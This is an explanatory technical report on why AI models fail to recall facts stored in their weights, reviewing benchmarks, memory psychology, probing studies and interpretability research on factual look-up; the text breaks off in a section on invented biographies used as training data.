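# Why multimodal models fail to use facts they have stored

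## What it means for a model to store a fact and not use it

Multimodal models are AI systems that take pictures as well as text and answer in text. In training they learn a very large number of facts about people, places, dishes and works of art, and they can repeat many of these facts when a question names its subject. They often get the same question wrong when a photograph replaces the name. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a schematic example that isn't based on a particular model. A language model asked which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in correctly answers "Argentina". A multimodal model containing that language model is asked the same question with a photograph instead of the name, and it names the wrong country even though it recognizes the glacier. Most of the 14 multimodal models that Venhoff and colleagues tested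 answered such questions less accurately from a picture than from a name.

In this report, the entity is the particular person, place, object, dish or work that a question is about, here the glacier. Recognition is working out from a picture which entity it shows. A stored fact is one that some test shows to be in the model's trained weights, and recall is using a stored fact in an answer when a task calls for it. The glacier question is a two-step question because the model has to identify the entity before it can supply a fact about it. Papers also use "encoded" or "possessed" for stored knowledge, and "activation", "retrieval" or "access" for recall.

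Huang, Ke and colleagues (2025) make the general claim that poor recall holds these models back. Their benchmark, *MM-OPERA*, asks models to find the link between items with no obvious connection. After reviewing low-scoring answers from three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, they concluded that "knowledge activation, rather than mere knowledge possession, represents a significant bottleneck". One of their cases pairs a map of the Sahara with the cover of a Chinese cartoon book. The link is the name Sanmao ("three hairs"), which belongs to the boy in the cartoon and is also the pen name of the Taiwanese writer of *The Stories of the Sahara*. Gemini 1.5 Flash missed this and made up a children's story set in the desert.

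Huang and colleagues suggest that the causes are inefficient indexing, fragmented representation and delayed updating of knowledge. Inefficient indexing would mean that the fact is in the weights but the cue in the question does not lead to it. Fragmented representation would mean that the model stores related information, such as a writer's name and her book, without connecting it. They do not explain delayed updating, but they may mean that older information continues to shape answers after newer information has entered the weights. Huang and colleagues ran no experiments on these causes, which are tested below against studies that looked inside models or questioned them systematically. Showing that Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to recall who Sanmao was also requires first showing that it had stored the fact, and the discussion of the case gives no result from asking it directly.

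*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that answers wrongly may never have learned the fact. Or it may name the club correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, which shows that it stored the fact but failed to recall it from the original question. Ordinary accuracy scores count both as the same error. The distinction matters in practice because a larger model or more training data would help with a missing fact, while a stored fact that the model fails to recall calls for changes in how the model uses what it already has.

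### The parts of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer has two sublayers that change the hidden states. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, so the hidden state for "it" in "Which country is it in?" can take on information from the words "Perito Moreno Glacier" earlier in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a simple neural network, works on each token's hidden state separately and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

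The sublayers' computations depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. A fact in an answer can come from the weights or from the prompt, for instance when a user pastes in an encyclopedia article or a search tool fetches one. Recall here means only getting a fact from the weights. Answering "Argentina" with the article in the prompt doesn't show that a model can recall the fact, because it could have taken the answer from the article.

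Models can also add to their own prompt. Many write text, called thinking, before the final answer, either because a user asks for it or because they were trained to. A model that first writes "this is the Perito Moreno Glacier" has the name in its prompt as tokens when it answers the question about the country.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can use probes and patching to study what happens between question and answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as the identity of the glacier, from the hidden states. Patching means copying hidden states or sublayer outputs from one run of a model into another and checking whether the answer changes. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, whereas patching can show that the answer depends on it.

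A picture has no words to turn into tokens, so developers have built multimodal models that take in pictures in several other ways. In an adapter model, such as those of the LLaVA family, a vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a small trained network, the adapter, converts these into the form that an existing language model takes as input. The picture then occupies places in the sequence alongside the text. Native multimodal models, among which Venhoff and colleagues include GPT-4o and Gemma 3, train on pictures and text together from the beginning. They differ from adapter models mainly in how they are trained, and may well have a vision encoder too. Cross-attention models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, leave the picture outside the text sequence and add attention blocks that feed the encoder's output into the language model. Of the 14 models in the comparison, eight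 were adapter models, five were native and one used cross-attention.

The model doesn't receive the words "Perito Moreno Glacier" by any of these routes. It has to use the picture to form an internal representation that can serve in place of the name. Venhoff and colleagues propose that whether the model uses the stored fact depends on how early in its layers this happens.

### Precedents in human memory

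Psychologists distinguished storing a memory from retrieving it long before language models existed. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, call a memory available if it is in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the current conditions. They played lists of words to high-school students around Toronto and analysed the records of 929 of them. Each word or group of words came after the name of its category, for example "weapons" and then "bomb" and "cannon". For the first test, half of the students got a sheet with numbered blank lines and half got a sheet with the category names printed on it. On the longest list with one word per category, which had 48 words, the students with category names recalled 19.8 more words than the others, an increase of 126%. Both groups had heard the same list under the same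 conditions, so they must have had the same words in storage when the test began, including many that the students with blank sheets could not produce.

However, a student who reads "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for such guessing on a list where the category names had made relatively little difference. Students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than students without them, and got 1.7 more correct. Lucky guesses would have accounted for only about 0.16 correct words, based on how often people produce such words by free association. Anyone who credits a model with a stored fact because it answered correctly after a hint should make a similar calculation. Tulving and Pearlstone also thought that recognition tests were only partly relevant, because they show people the word they are supposed to reproduce. Multiple-choice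 questions put to a model have the same weakness.

The best-known case of a memory that is available but temporarily inaccessible is the tip-of-the-tongue state. In the same year, Brown and McNeill, in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, read definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students. Students who felt sure that they knew a word and were about to recall it wrote down what they could about it. There were 360 such states, and in the 233 where the student turned out to know the word, guesses at the first letter were right 57% of the time. This looks like partial recall, but later work has cast doubt on that reading. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, report that Huebert and colleagues found in 2023 that people in the state made more guesses than people outside it, but the share of guesses that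 were correct was no higher.

A third precedent, from research on learning, is *inert knowledge*, which people seem to have but do not use when a problem calls for it. *Memory access* (Adams, Kasserman and colleagues, 1988) describes a 1983 demonstration by Perfetto, Bransford and Franks. Students had to explain how a man could marry 20 women in one town, divorce none of them and break no law. Some had earlier read the clue "A minister marries several people each week." Those told to use what they had read did very well on problems of this sort, but those not told to did no better than students who had never seen the clues. Adams and colleagues then found that students solved more of the problems without prompting if they had heard each clue as a small puzzle with its solution (it is possible to marry several people each week if one is a minister). This was apparently because they had taken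 in the information in the way they would later need it.

The German review *Träges Wissen* (1996) sorts explanations of inert knowledge into three types. One holds that the person has the knowledge but fails to direct its use. Another holds that the knowledge has the wrong structure for the task, which is close to what Huang and colleagues mean by fragmentation. The third, more radical type holds that knowledge is always bound to the situation in which someone acquired it, and that it is a mistake to expect it to carry over. Applied to a model, this would mean that the weights may contain no single item "the Perito Moreno Glacier is in Argentina" that any suitable question could retrieve, only a disposition to produce "Argentina" after certain words. Because this is a serious possibility, "stored" is tied here to the result of a test, which avoids assuming that facts are separate items in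 the weights.

Calderon and colleagues borrow the terms "encoding" and "recall" from human memory, and they say a fact that a model produces only after thinking is like a word on the tip of the tongue. The comparison is useful up to a point, but it can mislead. For Cleary and Schwartz, the tip-of-the-tongue state is a feeling, and without that feeling there is only a failure to recall. A model's wrong answer may give no sign that the right one was close. The invented desert story about Sanmao, for example, reads as fluently as a true one would. Researchers therefore need to measure a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right, rather than assume it.

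In the glacier example, the model gets to the name but fails to recall the fact. The opposite can also happen. One of the two authors once sat across the aisle from a famous actor and could list his films but could not recall his name, Robert Duvall.

Tulving and Pearlstone knew exactly which words their students had heard a few minutes before. Outside researchers can seldom inspect a leading model's training data, so they have to infer what it stores from its answers. In one respect a model is easier to test than a person, because its weights stay the same between questions and stored facts don't fade. But this holds only when all the questions go to the same model. The glacier illustration compares a multimodal model with the text-only model it came from. Training on pictures may have altered the weights, so the wrong answer could in principle mean that the fact is gone. Asking the multimodal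 model about the glacier by name would show whether it is.

### Four ways to miss the answer

If the multimodal model answers the question about the photograph with "Chile", or names no country, at least four things may have happened.

| Outcome | Response to the photograph | Response to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fact not stored | A wrong country | No way of asking brings out "Argentina" |
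| Entity not recognised | The wrong glacier, or none, and so a wrong country | "Argentina" when the question gives the name |
| Fact not recalled | The right glacier but a wrong country | "Argentina" when the question gives the name |
| Answer withheld | A refusal, or a reply that it cannot tell | "Argentina" when the user presses for an answer |

A storage failure is a wrong answer of the kind in the top row. A recall failure is a wrong answer about a fact that another test shows to be stored. When the question involves a picture, the term applies only if the model has recognised the entity. To enforce this condition in their benchmark, Venhoff and colleagues first ask the model what the picture shows and discard the question if it gets the entity wrong.

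The rows of the table overlap more than they appear to. Recognition also depends on stored knowledge, in this case of what the glacier looks like. A model may have stored many facts under an entity's name and still fail to recognise the entity because it never learned its appearance. A model that withholds an answer also does not always have the fact. When Huang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a centaur and a calendar page for May and June, it described both correctly but called them unrelated. The intended link was the zodiac, where the centaur stands for Sagittarius, which is opposite Gemini, the sign that falls in May and June. They attribute the failure to both excessive caution and a gap in knowledge retrieval, and the model's answer is consistent with either.

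Another of their cases pairs a picture of a basket of peaches with one of a basketball hoop. The first basketball hoops were peach baskets, but Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed that both pictures show a container and its contents. Huang and colleagues list this as a failure to retrieve historical knowledge in their general discussion, but their notes on the case attribute it to faulty perception and overgeneralisation. A wrong answer alone could have either cause, so distinguishing them requires asking the same model further questions about the pictures and about the history of basketball.

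## Telling a missing fact from one that cannot be recalled

Researchers have two ways to tell whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it. They can ask about the same fact in several forms and compare the answers, which works with any model they can query. Or they can examine the probabilities and hidden states behind an answer, which usually requires access to the model's weights. The studies below use only text questions, although several of the models they cover also accept images, so the errors cannot come from failing to recognize what an image shows.

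### One fact, ten questions

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and tested 13 models on it. Each fact connects a subject, which comes first in the article, with an object, which comes later. A direct question asks for the object (the club, in the Oasis example), and a reverse question asks for the subject (the band).

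Each fact comes with ten questions, two of which test storage. In these, the model reads the article up to the point where the object would appear, typically about 100 words, and then either completes the sentence or answers a direct question asked in its place. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the text breaks off after "along with bassist", and the model must supply the name Bobby Paterson. Four questions come without the article: a direct and a reverse question worded much like the original, and a more conversational version of each. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

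The model answers each question eight times. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers as correct, incorrect, partly correct or ungradable, and only the first two categories enter the question's grade:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

If a model gives three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four that are neither, its grade is 0.75. The model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two questions that include the article's text. It counts as "known" if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. The storage tests never allow thinking, because a model that thinks could work out an answer from other facts. The direct and reverse questions are asked both with and without thinking.

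Together these rules sort facts into five profiles. For Oasis and the Boardwalk they would look like this:

- **Encoding failure:** the model cannot supply the club's name even with the article in front of it, and it fails at least one of the four questions with or without thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the model supplies the name with the article, but fails at least one of the four questions even after thinking.
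- **Direct recall:** the model supplies the name with the article and passes all four questions without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the model supplies the name with the article, but needs to think before it can pass all four questions.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model fails with the article but passes all four questions after thinking, perhaps by reasoning about which Manchester clubs hosted new bands.

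When a model answers without thinking, it fails to recall the facts in both the second and the fourth profile. The table gives the shares for five of the models, as percentages of all gradable facts.

| Model | Stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
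| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro thus stored nearly everything but failed to recall 25.8% of the facts without thinking, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. Thinking reduced these shares to 10.9% and 12.2%. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Those models also became more consistent over the eight attempts. When Calderon and colleagues merely prompted the larger Gemma 3 models to think step by step, the models got more questions right at least once but fewer right reliably.

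Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones, even when the model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that most rare facts are present in the weights and that the difficulty is in recalling them. Earlier studies had attributed errors on rare facts to limited capacity.

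Twelve of the 13 models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and both reverse questions for 74%. This matches the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A. With multiple-choice questions, however, nine models did better on the reverse versions and the other four did about equally well. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

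### How the pass rules affect the results

The test for "known" is stricter than the test for "stored", because a model must pass all four questions for the first but only one of two for the second. Suppose the article's text gave no help and a model passed each question 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would fail both storage questions for only 1% of facts, so 99% would count as stored. It would pass all four knowledge questions for 0.9⁴, or 66%, of facts. The model would show a 33-point gap between storage and knowledge even though every question was equally easy for it.

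Calderon and colleagues chose the two rules deliberately. One success is enough to show that a fact is in the weights, whereas a model that really knows a fact should still answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed. Both definitions are reasonable, and a stored fact that fails any of the four questions does involve a recall failure. But the further claim that recall is the "bottleneck" is a problem because it compares the two rates as if they were on the same scale.

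Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one question about Oasis is more likely to pass another. If GPT-5's results were independent, its 95.3% for storage would imply that it passed each question 78% of the time and would count as knowing only 38% of the facts. The actual figure was 62%. The rules therefore create a smaller gap than this calculation suggests. How much smaller can't be worked out from the two headline rates, but GPT-5's results by direction allow a rough estimate. It passed all four questions for about 65% of its stored facts, but both direct questions for 83%. If recall means only producing the same answer that the storage tests ask for, the shortfall drops by about half, from 35% to 17%.

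A fairer comparison would use the same question twice, once with the article's text before it and once without. Venhoff and colleagues come closer to this by comparing a photograph with a name.

The objection holds against the result for rare facts. A model that passed each question 95% of the time for popular facts and 85% of the time for rare ones would store 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, but it would know 81% and 52%. A drop of 10 points on every question would thus produce a gap of 2 points in storage and 29 in recall. Gemini 3 Pro's gaps of 5 and 21 points are therefore no evidence that rarity harms recall more than storage, since rare facts could simply be harder in every form. Still, Gemini 3 Pro produced the great majority of rare facts in at least one form, which counts against the view that it never learned them, provided that it wasn't guessing.

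The paper's conclusion about model size has a similar problem. As the Gemma 3 models grow from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (weights), the share of all facts that they store but can't recall directly rises from 13.5% to 40.2%. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that size improves storage more than access. But the largest model has stored far more facts that it could fail to recall. Without thinking, the smallest model recalled about 6% of the facts it had stored and the largest about 47%, so recall also improved a great deal.

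The difference between direct and reverse questions is much more reliable, because the model has to pass two questions out of two in both directions. Selecting facts by the storage tests could still favour direct questions, since those tests also ask for the object. But Calderon and colleagues repeated the comparison on all facts, stored or not, and still found reverse questions substantially harder. The result also held when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people.

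The multiple-choice scores are consistent with the fact being stored, but they do not show that it is stored in both directions. Calderon and colleagues argue that models must have the association in both directions if they can pick the right answer to a reverse question. However, the options include the name that the model failed to produce. For example, when a model is asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, "Love and Money" is one of the four options, so the model can use the fact in its original direction, from the band to its bassist. The question also rules out another option, "Friends Again".

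The gain from thinking is a like-for-like comparison, because the model answers the same four questions under the same rule with and without thinking. The profiles slightly overstate this gain, since they count the facts that thinking recovers but not the few it loses. Calderon and colleagues also report that thinking recovers a much smaller share of the facts a model has not stored than of those it has, under 20% in the models trained to think. They take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model reach stored facts rather than derive new ones.

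The pass rules may well enlarge this contrast, though they do not create it directly. A stored fact can miss the "known" category by failing just one of the four questions. A fact that failed both storage tests has probably failed most of the four, so thinking has more answers to correct. Comparing facts that had passed the same number of questions before thinking would remove this difference. The numbers are also small, as Gemini 3 Pro failed to store only about 40 facts.

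Thinking narrows the recall gaps between rare and popular facts and between reverse and direct questions, but it does not recover a larger share of the harder facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, but the model had failed to recall more of the rare facts without thinking. Thinking recovered about 55% of those rare facts, compared with about 73% of the popular facts the model had missed. For GPT-5, the gains were 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, about 70% of the failures in each case.

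### Guessing from the article's text

The storage tests use the article to prompt the model's memory, but the article may also help the model guess. Tulving and Pearlstone's category names raised the same problem. If the text before the gap says that Oasis formed in Manchester, a model that knows the city's music clubs could guess the Boardwalk without having stored anything about the band's first gig. A model that is not allowed to think before answering can't write out this inference, but it can still make a good guess.

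Calderon and colleagues tried to keep guessable facts out of the benchmark. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject gaps such as the one in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ...", which a model can fill with "South Africa" without knowing anything about the airline. To allow for lucky guesses, as Tulving and Pearlstone did, researchers could also run the storage tests on articles about events after a model's training ended. The model could not have stored those facts, so any passes would have to come from the text.

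Few of the answers can be obvious from the text alone, because Gemma 3 1B was given the same articles and passed a storage test for only 14.3% of the facts, and it must have stored some of those. A large model has more background knowledge to guess with, though, so its rate of lucky guesses could be higher.

The selection of facts has a smaller effect. Calderon and colleagues checked 237 facts by hand because their four frontier models had all failed at least one of the ten questions, and they removed 43 as faulty. If all 43 had stayed in and counted as not stored, Gemini 3 Pro's storage rate would have been about 96% instead of 98%. Faulty questions should be removed, but looking for them mainly among failures leaves in those that models happened to pass. More importantly, every fact comes from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so the 98% storage rate is weak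 evidence about facts that appear only in, say, a regional newspaper or a museum catalogue.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

When a model answers wrongly, the right answer may have been among the next most probable tokens. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in nine models in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives Olympia a high probability. They measure Hits@k, the share of questions for which a match for the right answer is among the k most probable tokens. For Llama 3 8B on questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, they report 17.2% at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5. Their appendix gives lower figures for k = 5, with 48.3% for the most popular entities and less for the others. At k = 100, the figure for popular entities reaches 90.5%.

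These numbers greatly overstate what the model has stored. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "ing" counts as a match for "Washington". Among 100 tokens, accidental matches must be common. The scores are too high even at k = 1, where only the token the model chose can count. Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% at k = 1, but its complete answers were right for at most 9.8% of the questions in any popularity group.

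Tao and colleagues also ran a more convincing experiment. Their prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure". When it did, they replaced that reply with the most probable informative token and let the model continue. This raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on popular DBpedia entities from 11.2% to 23.0%, the largest improvement for any model. Most improved by less than 5 points. Models therefore sometimes reply "unsure" when they can give the correct answer. But the experiment recovers far fewer answers than Llama 3 70B's Hits@100 of 92.1% would suggest, even considering that it doesn't change confidently wrong answers.

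Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid matching fragments of words by scoring complete answers. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question they collect right and wrong candidates, form every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

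A model knows the fact perfectly if K = 1. K depends on how the answers are scored. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying that a proposed answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's hidden state after the question and the candidate answer. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than every external score.

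One of the study's questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by the model's probability of generating them put BMW first and ordered only three pairs correctly (K = 0.375). Asking the model to judge each candidate got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight.

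Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B, so no single figure describes how much hidden knowledge language models have.

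Most of the candidate answers came from sampling the models 1,000 times per question. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer by hand, and for 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above all the wrong ones. The share was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. If the probe measures knowledge, repeated sampling will not bring out some stored facts. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing right answers had been available to choose. However, because the experimenters supply the right answer, this test is closer to recognition than to recall.

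### Does a probe find knowledge or learn it?

A probe has to be trained, so its success might reflect what it has learned rather than what the model has stored. To rule out the simplest version of this problem, in which the probe learns the test answers themselves, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test questions. It therefore cannot have learned who makes the Volvo B58. They also trained it mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing the right answer with a wrong one. This pushed the probe to tell apart answers to the same question, rather than only detect whether the topic was familiar to the model.

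The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. In its training data, the right answers matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes a model's output more erratic. The right answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand also had the database's wording. A check that used only the wording, not the hidden states, would show how much this matters.

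In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logic problems and tried to predict which conclusions were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, beat probes on the model's hidden states by 12 to 13 points. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The visible features of a spouse's name or a record label's name reveal less about whether the answer is correct, so they are probably less of a problem in *Inside-Out*, but that study does not rule them out.

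Villuri and colleagues mainly object that most so-called hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half were invalid. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Ranking the conclusions by how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no" was right 89% of the time, without a probe. This preference was usually stronger for valid conclusions, but it was always strong enough to produce a "yes". Raising the threshold for a "yes" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

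This explanation does not apply to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how answers are ranked, and a constant bias towards "yes" does not change the ranking. One of Gekhman and colleagues' external scores was the model's probability of calling a proposed answer correct, and the probe still did better. But their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and they tried three, so a better way of using the output probabilities might close some of the remaining gap. Villuri and colleagues tested logic and simple spatial problems, not stored facts.

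Another check is whether a probe on a different model's hidden states predicts the first model's correctness just as well. If it does, both probes may be detecting something general about the question, such as its difficulty. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage overall, but had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed. This is evidence of information specific to the model, but the effect is much smaller than the raw success of probes suggests. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* that probes chose the right option more often than the models did. However, these probes had been trained on the right options for each dataset, so they could have picked up regularities in the questions as well as the models' knowledge.

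The most direct test requires knowing what a model was trained on. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. For facts about entities that appear only once in that data, probes scored 84%, while the models answered 54% of the questions correctly. The two percentages measure performance on different tasks, so the 30-point gap is not the share of facts that the models store but fail to recall.

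The more useful test used events from after the models' release, which the models could not have stored. Without examples in the prompt, probes scored 71–83% on material from the training data and only 51–64% on the new events. A probe that had simply learned to answer such questions should have scored about the same on both. The comparison isn't perfect, because Ye and colleagues kept only the new questions that the models always got wrong, and news differs from encyclopedia entries in other ways. With five examples in the prompt, the probe on the largest model also reached 70% on one set of new events. A probe can therefore score 70% on facts the model hasn't stored, so a claim of hidden knowledge needs a comparison with facts the model never saw.

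## How a language model stores and looks up a fact

Researchers can use text alone to test two of the causes of poor recall that Huang and colleagues proposed: inefficient indexing and fragmented representation. Some have looked for these faults by tracing facts through the layers of models that were already trained. Others have trained models on invented facts, so that they know exactly which facts each model's training text contained and how they were worded.

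### From the name to the answer

An MLP sublayer can work as a memory. Its first set of weights compares a token's hidden state with many patterns (keys). For each key that matches, the second set of weights adds the corresponding list of numbers (a value) to the hidden state. A fact could be stored this way if a key matched "Space Needle" and its value made "Seattle" more likely.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where this happens. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Each statement went through the model normally, then with noise added to the tokens of the name, and then with the same noise but one hidden state patched in from the normal run. The effect of that hidden state is

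effect = P(right answer with noise and the patch) − P(right answer with noise only)

Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Patching in just the layer 15 hidden state of the name's last token restored 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect of the MLP sublayers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLP sublayers store facts about an entity and add them to the hidden state at the end of its name.

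They then changed the weights of one MLP sublayer so that an entity's key produced a new value, such as one that places the Space Needle in Paris. The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts. This is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it seems, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the best layers to edit often differ from the layers that tracing identifies.

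*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how a model gets from the name in a prompt to the answer. The study used GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is Apple. It describes the process in three steps.

1. Early MLP sublayers enrich the hidden state at the last token of the name with many attributes of the entity. For "Iron Man", the tokens that could be read from this hidden state included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 cut the share of such related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
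2. Attention carries the relation, here ownership, to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token picks the requested attribute out of the enriched hidden state. Blocking attention from the last token to the name at this stage lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

The third step selects the answer from many candidates. When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens readable at the name. Attention extracted the answer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, and MLP sublayers at the last token did so for 31.3%, with some overlap, so the original account already had exceptions.

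### More than one route

Later work supports the order of these steps. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the blocking experiment in English and other languages and found that the relation and the entity reach the last token in layers 10 to 20 in both cases. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested four models and found that the relation starts to control the output earlier than the entity does, by 31–44% of the model's depth. In a prompt asking for the capital of France, for example, "capital" would start to control the output before "France" does.

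The idea that each fact is stored in one fixed place has held up less well. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the hidden state at her name after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the models needed no further processing of the subject's name after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They also replaced the output of some layers with hidden states from a prompt about Bill Gates, and found that most facts needed several layers, which were often not consecutive.

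For about 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer. This set ends much deeper, at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. The researchers could not tell whether models use these deeper layers in ordinary operation. If they do, a model could still retrieve facts about an entity that it identifies only in later layers, as may happen with a picture.

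Other studies find something closer to an index. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single MLP neurons (one key with its value) that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. They tested 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, and for 99% of them the best candidate neuron was in the first six layers. Reversing the sign of the "Obama" neuron's output cut a measure of recall about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 and left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. The method had a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities.

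Yona and colleagues also replaced names with the letter X, gave X the hidden state of an average entity and switched on one entity's neuron. The right answer was then among the five most probable tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. The model could already answer these questions when given the name, and the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention for each entity, which inflates the result. Misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages mostly led to the same neuron. The effects were weaker in six other models, so such neurons may be only one of several ways to organise facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also found that model families differ. Recall was concentrated in early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 and Llama but in early attention in Qwen2.5.

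Look-up also depends on the rest of the question. A question about a country's president needs a different answer for 2005 than for 2015. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two routes by which a year affects the answer in four models. The year can alter the hidden state at the entity's name, or information about the year can pass directly to the last token, where MLP sublayers then favour the answer for that year. The models used both routes for most questions. For facts learned in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) traced one route to MLP sublayers in the final layers, just before the answer.

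Geva et al. and Hochman et al. examined only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results do not show where recall fails when a model has stored a fact but cannot produce it. Training experiments address that question more directly.

### One invented biography

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences, with about 50 possible templates for each sentence. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

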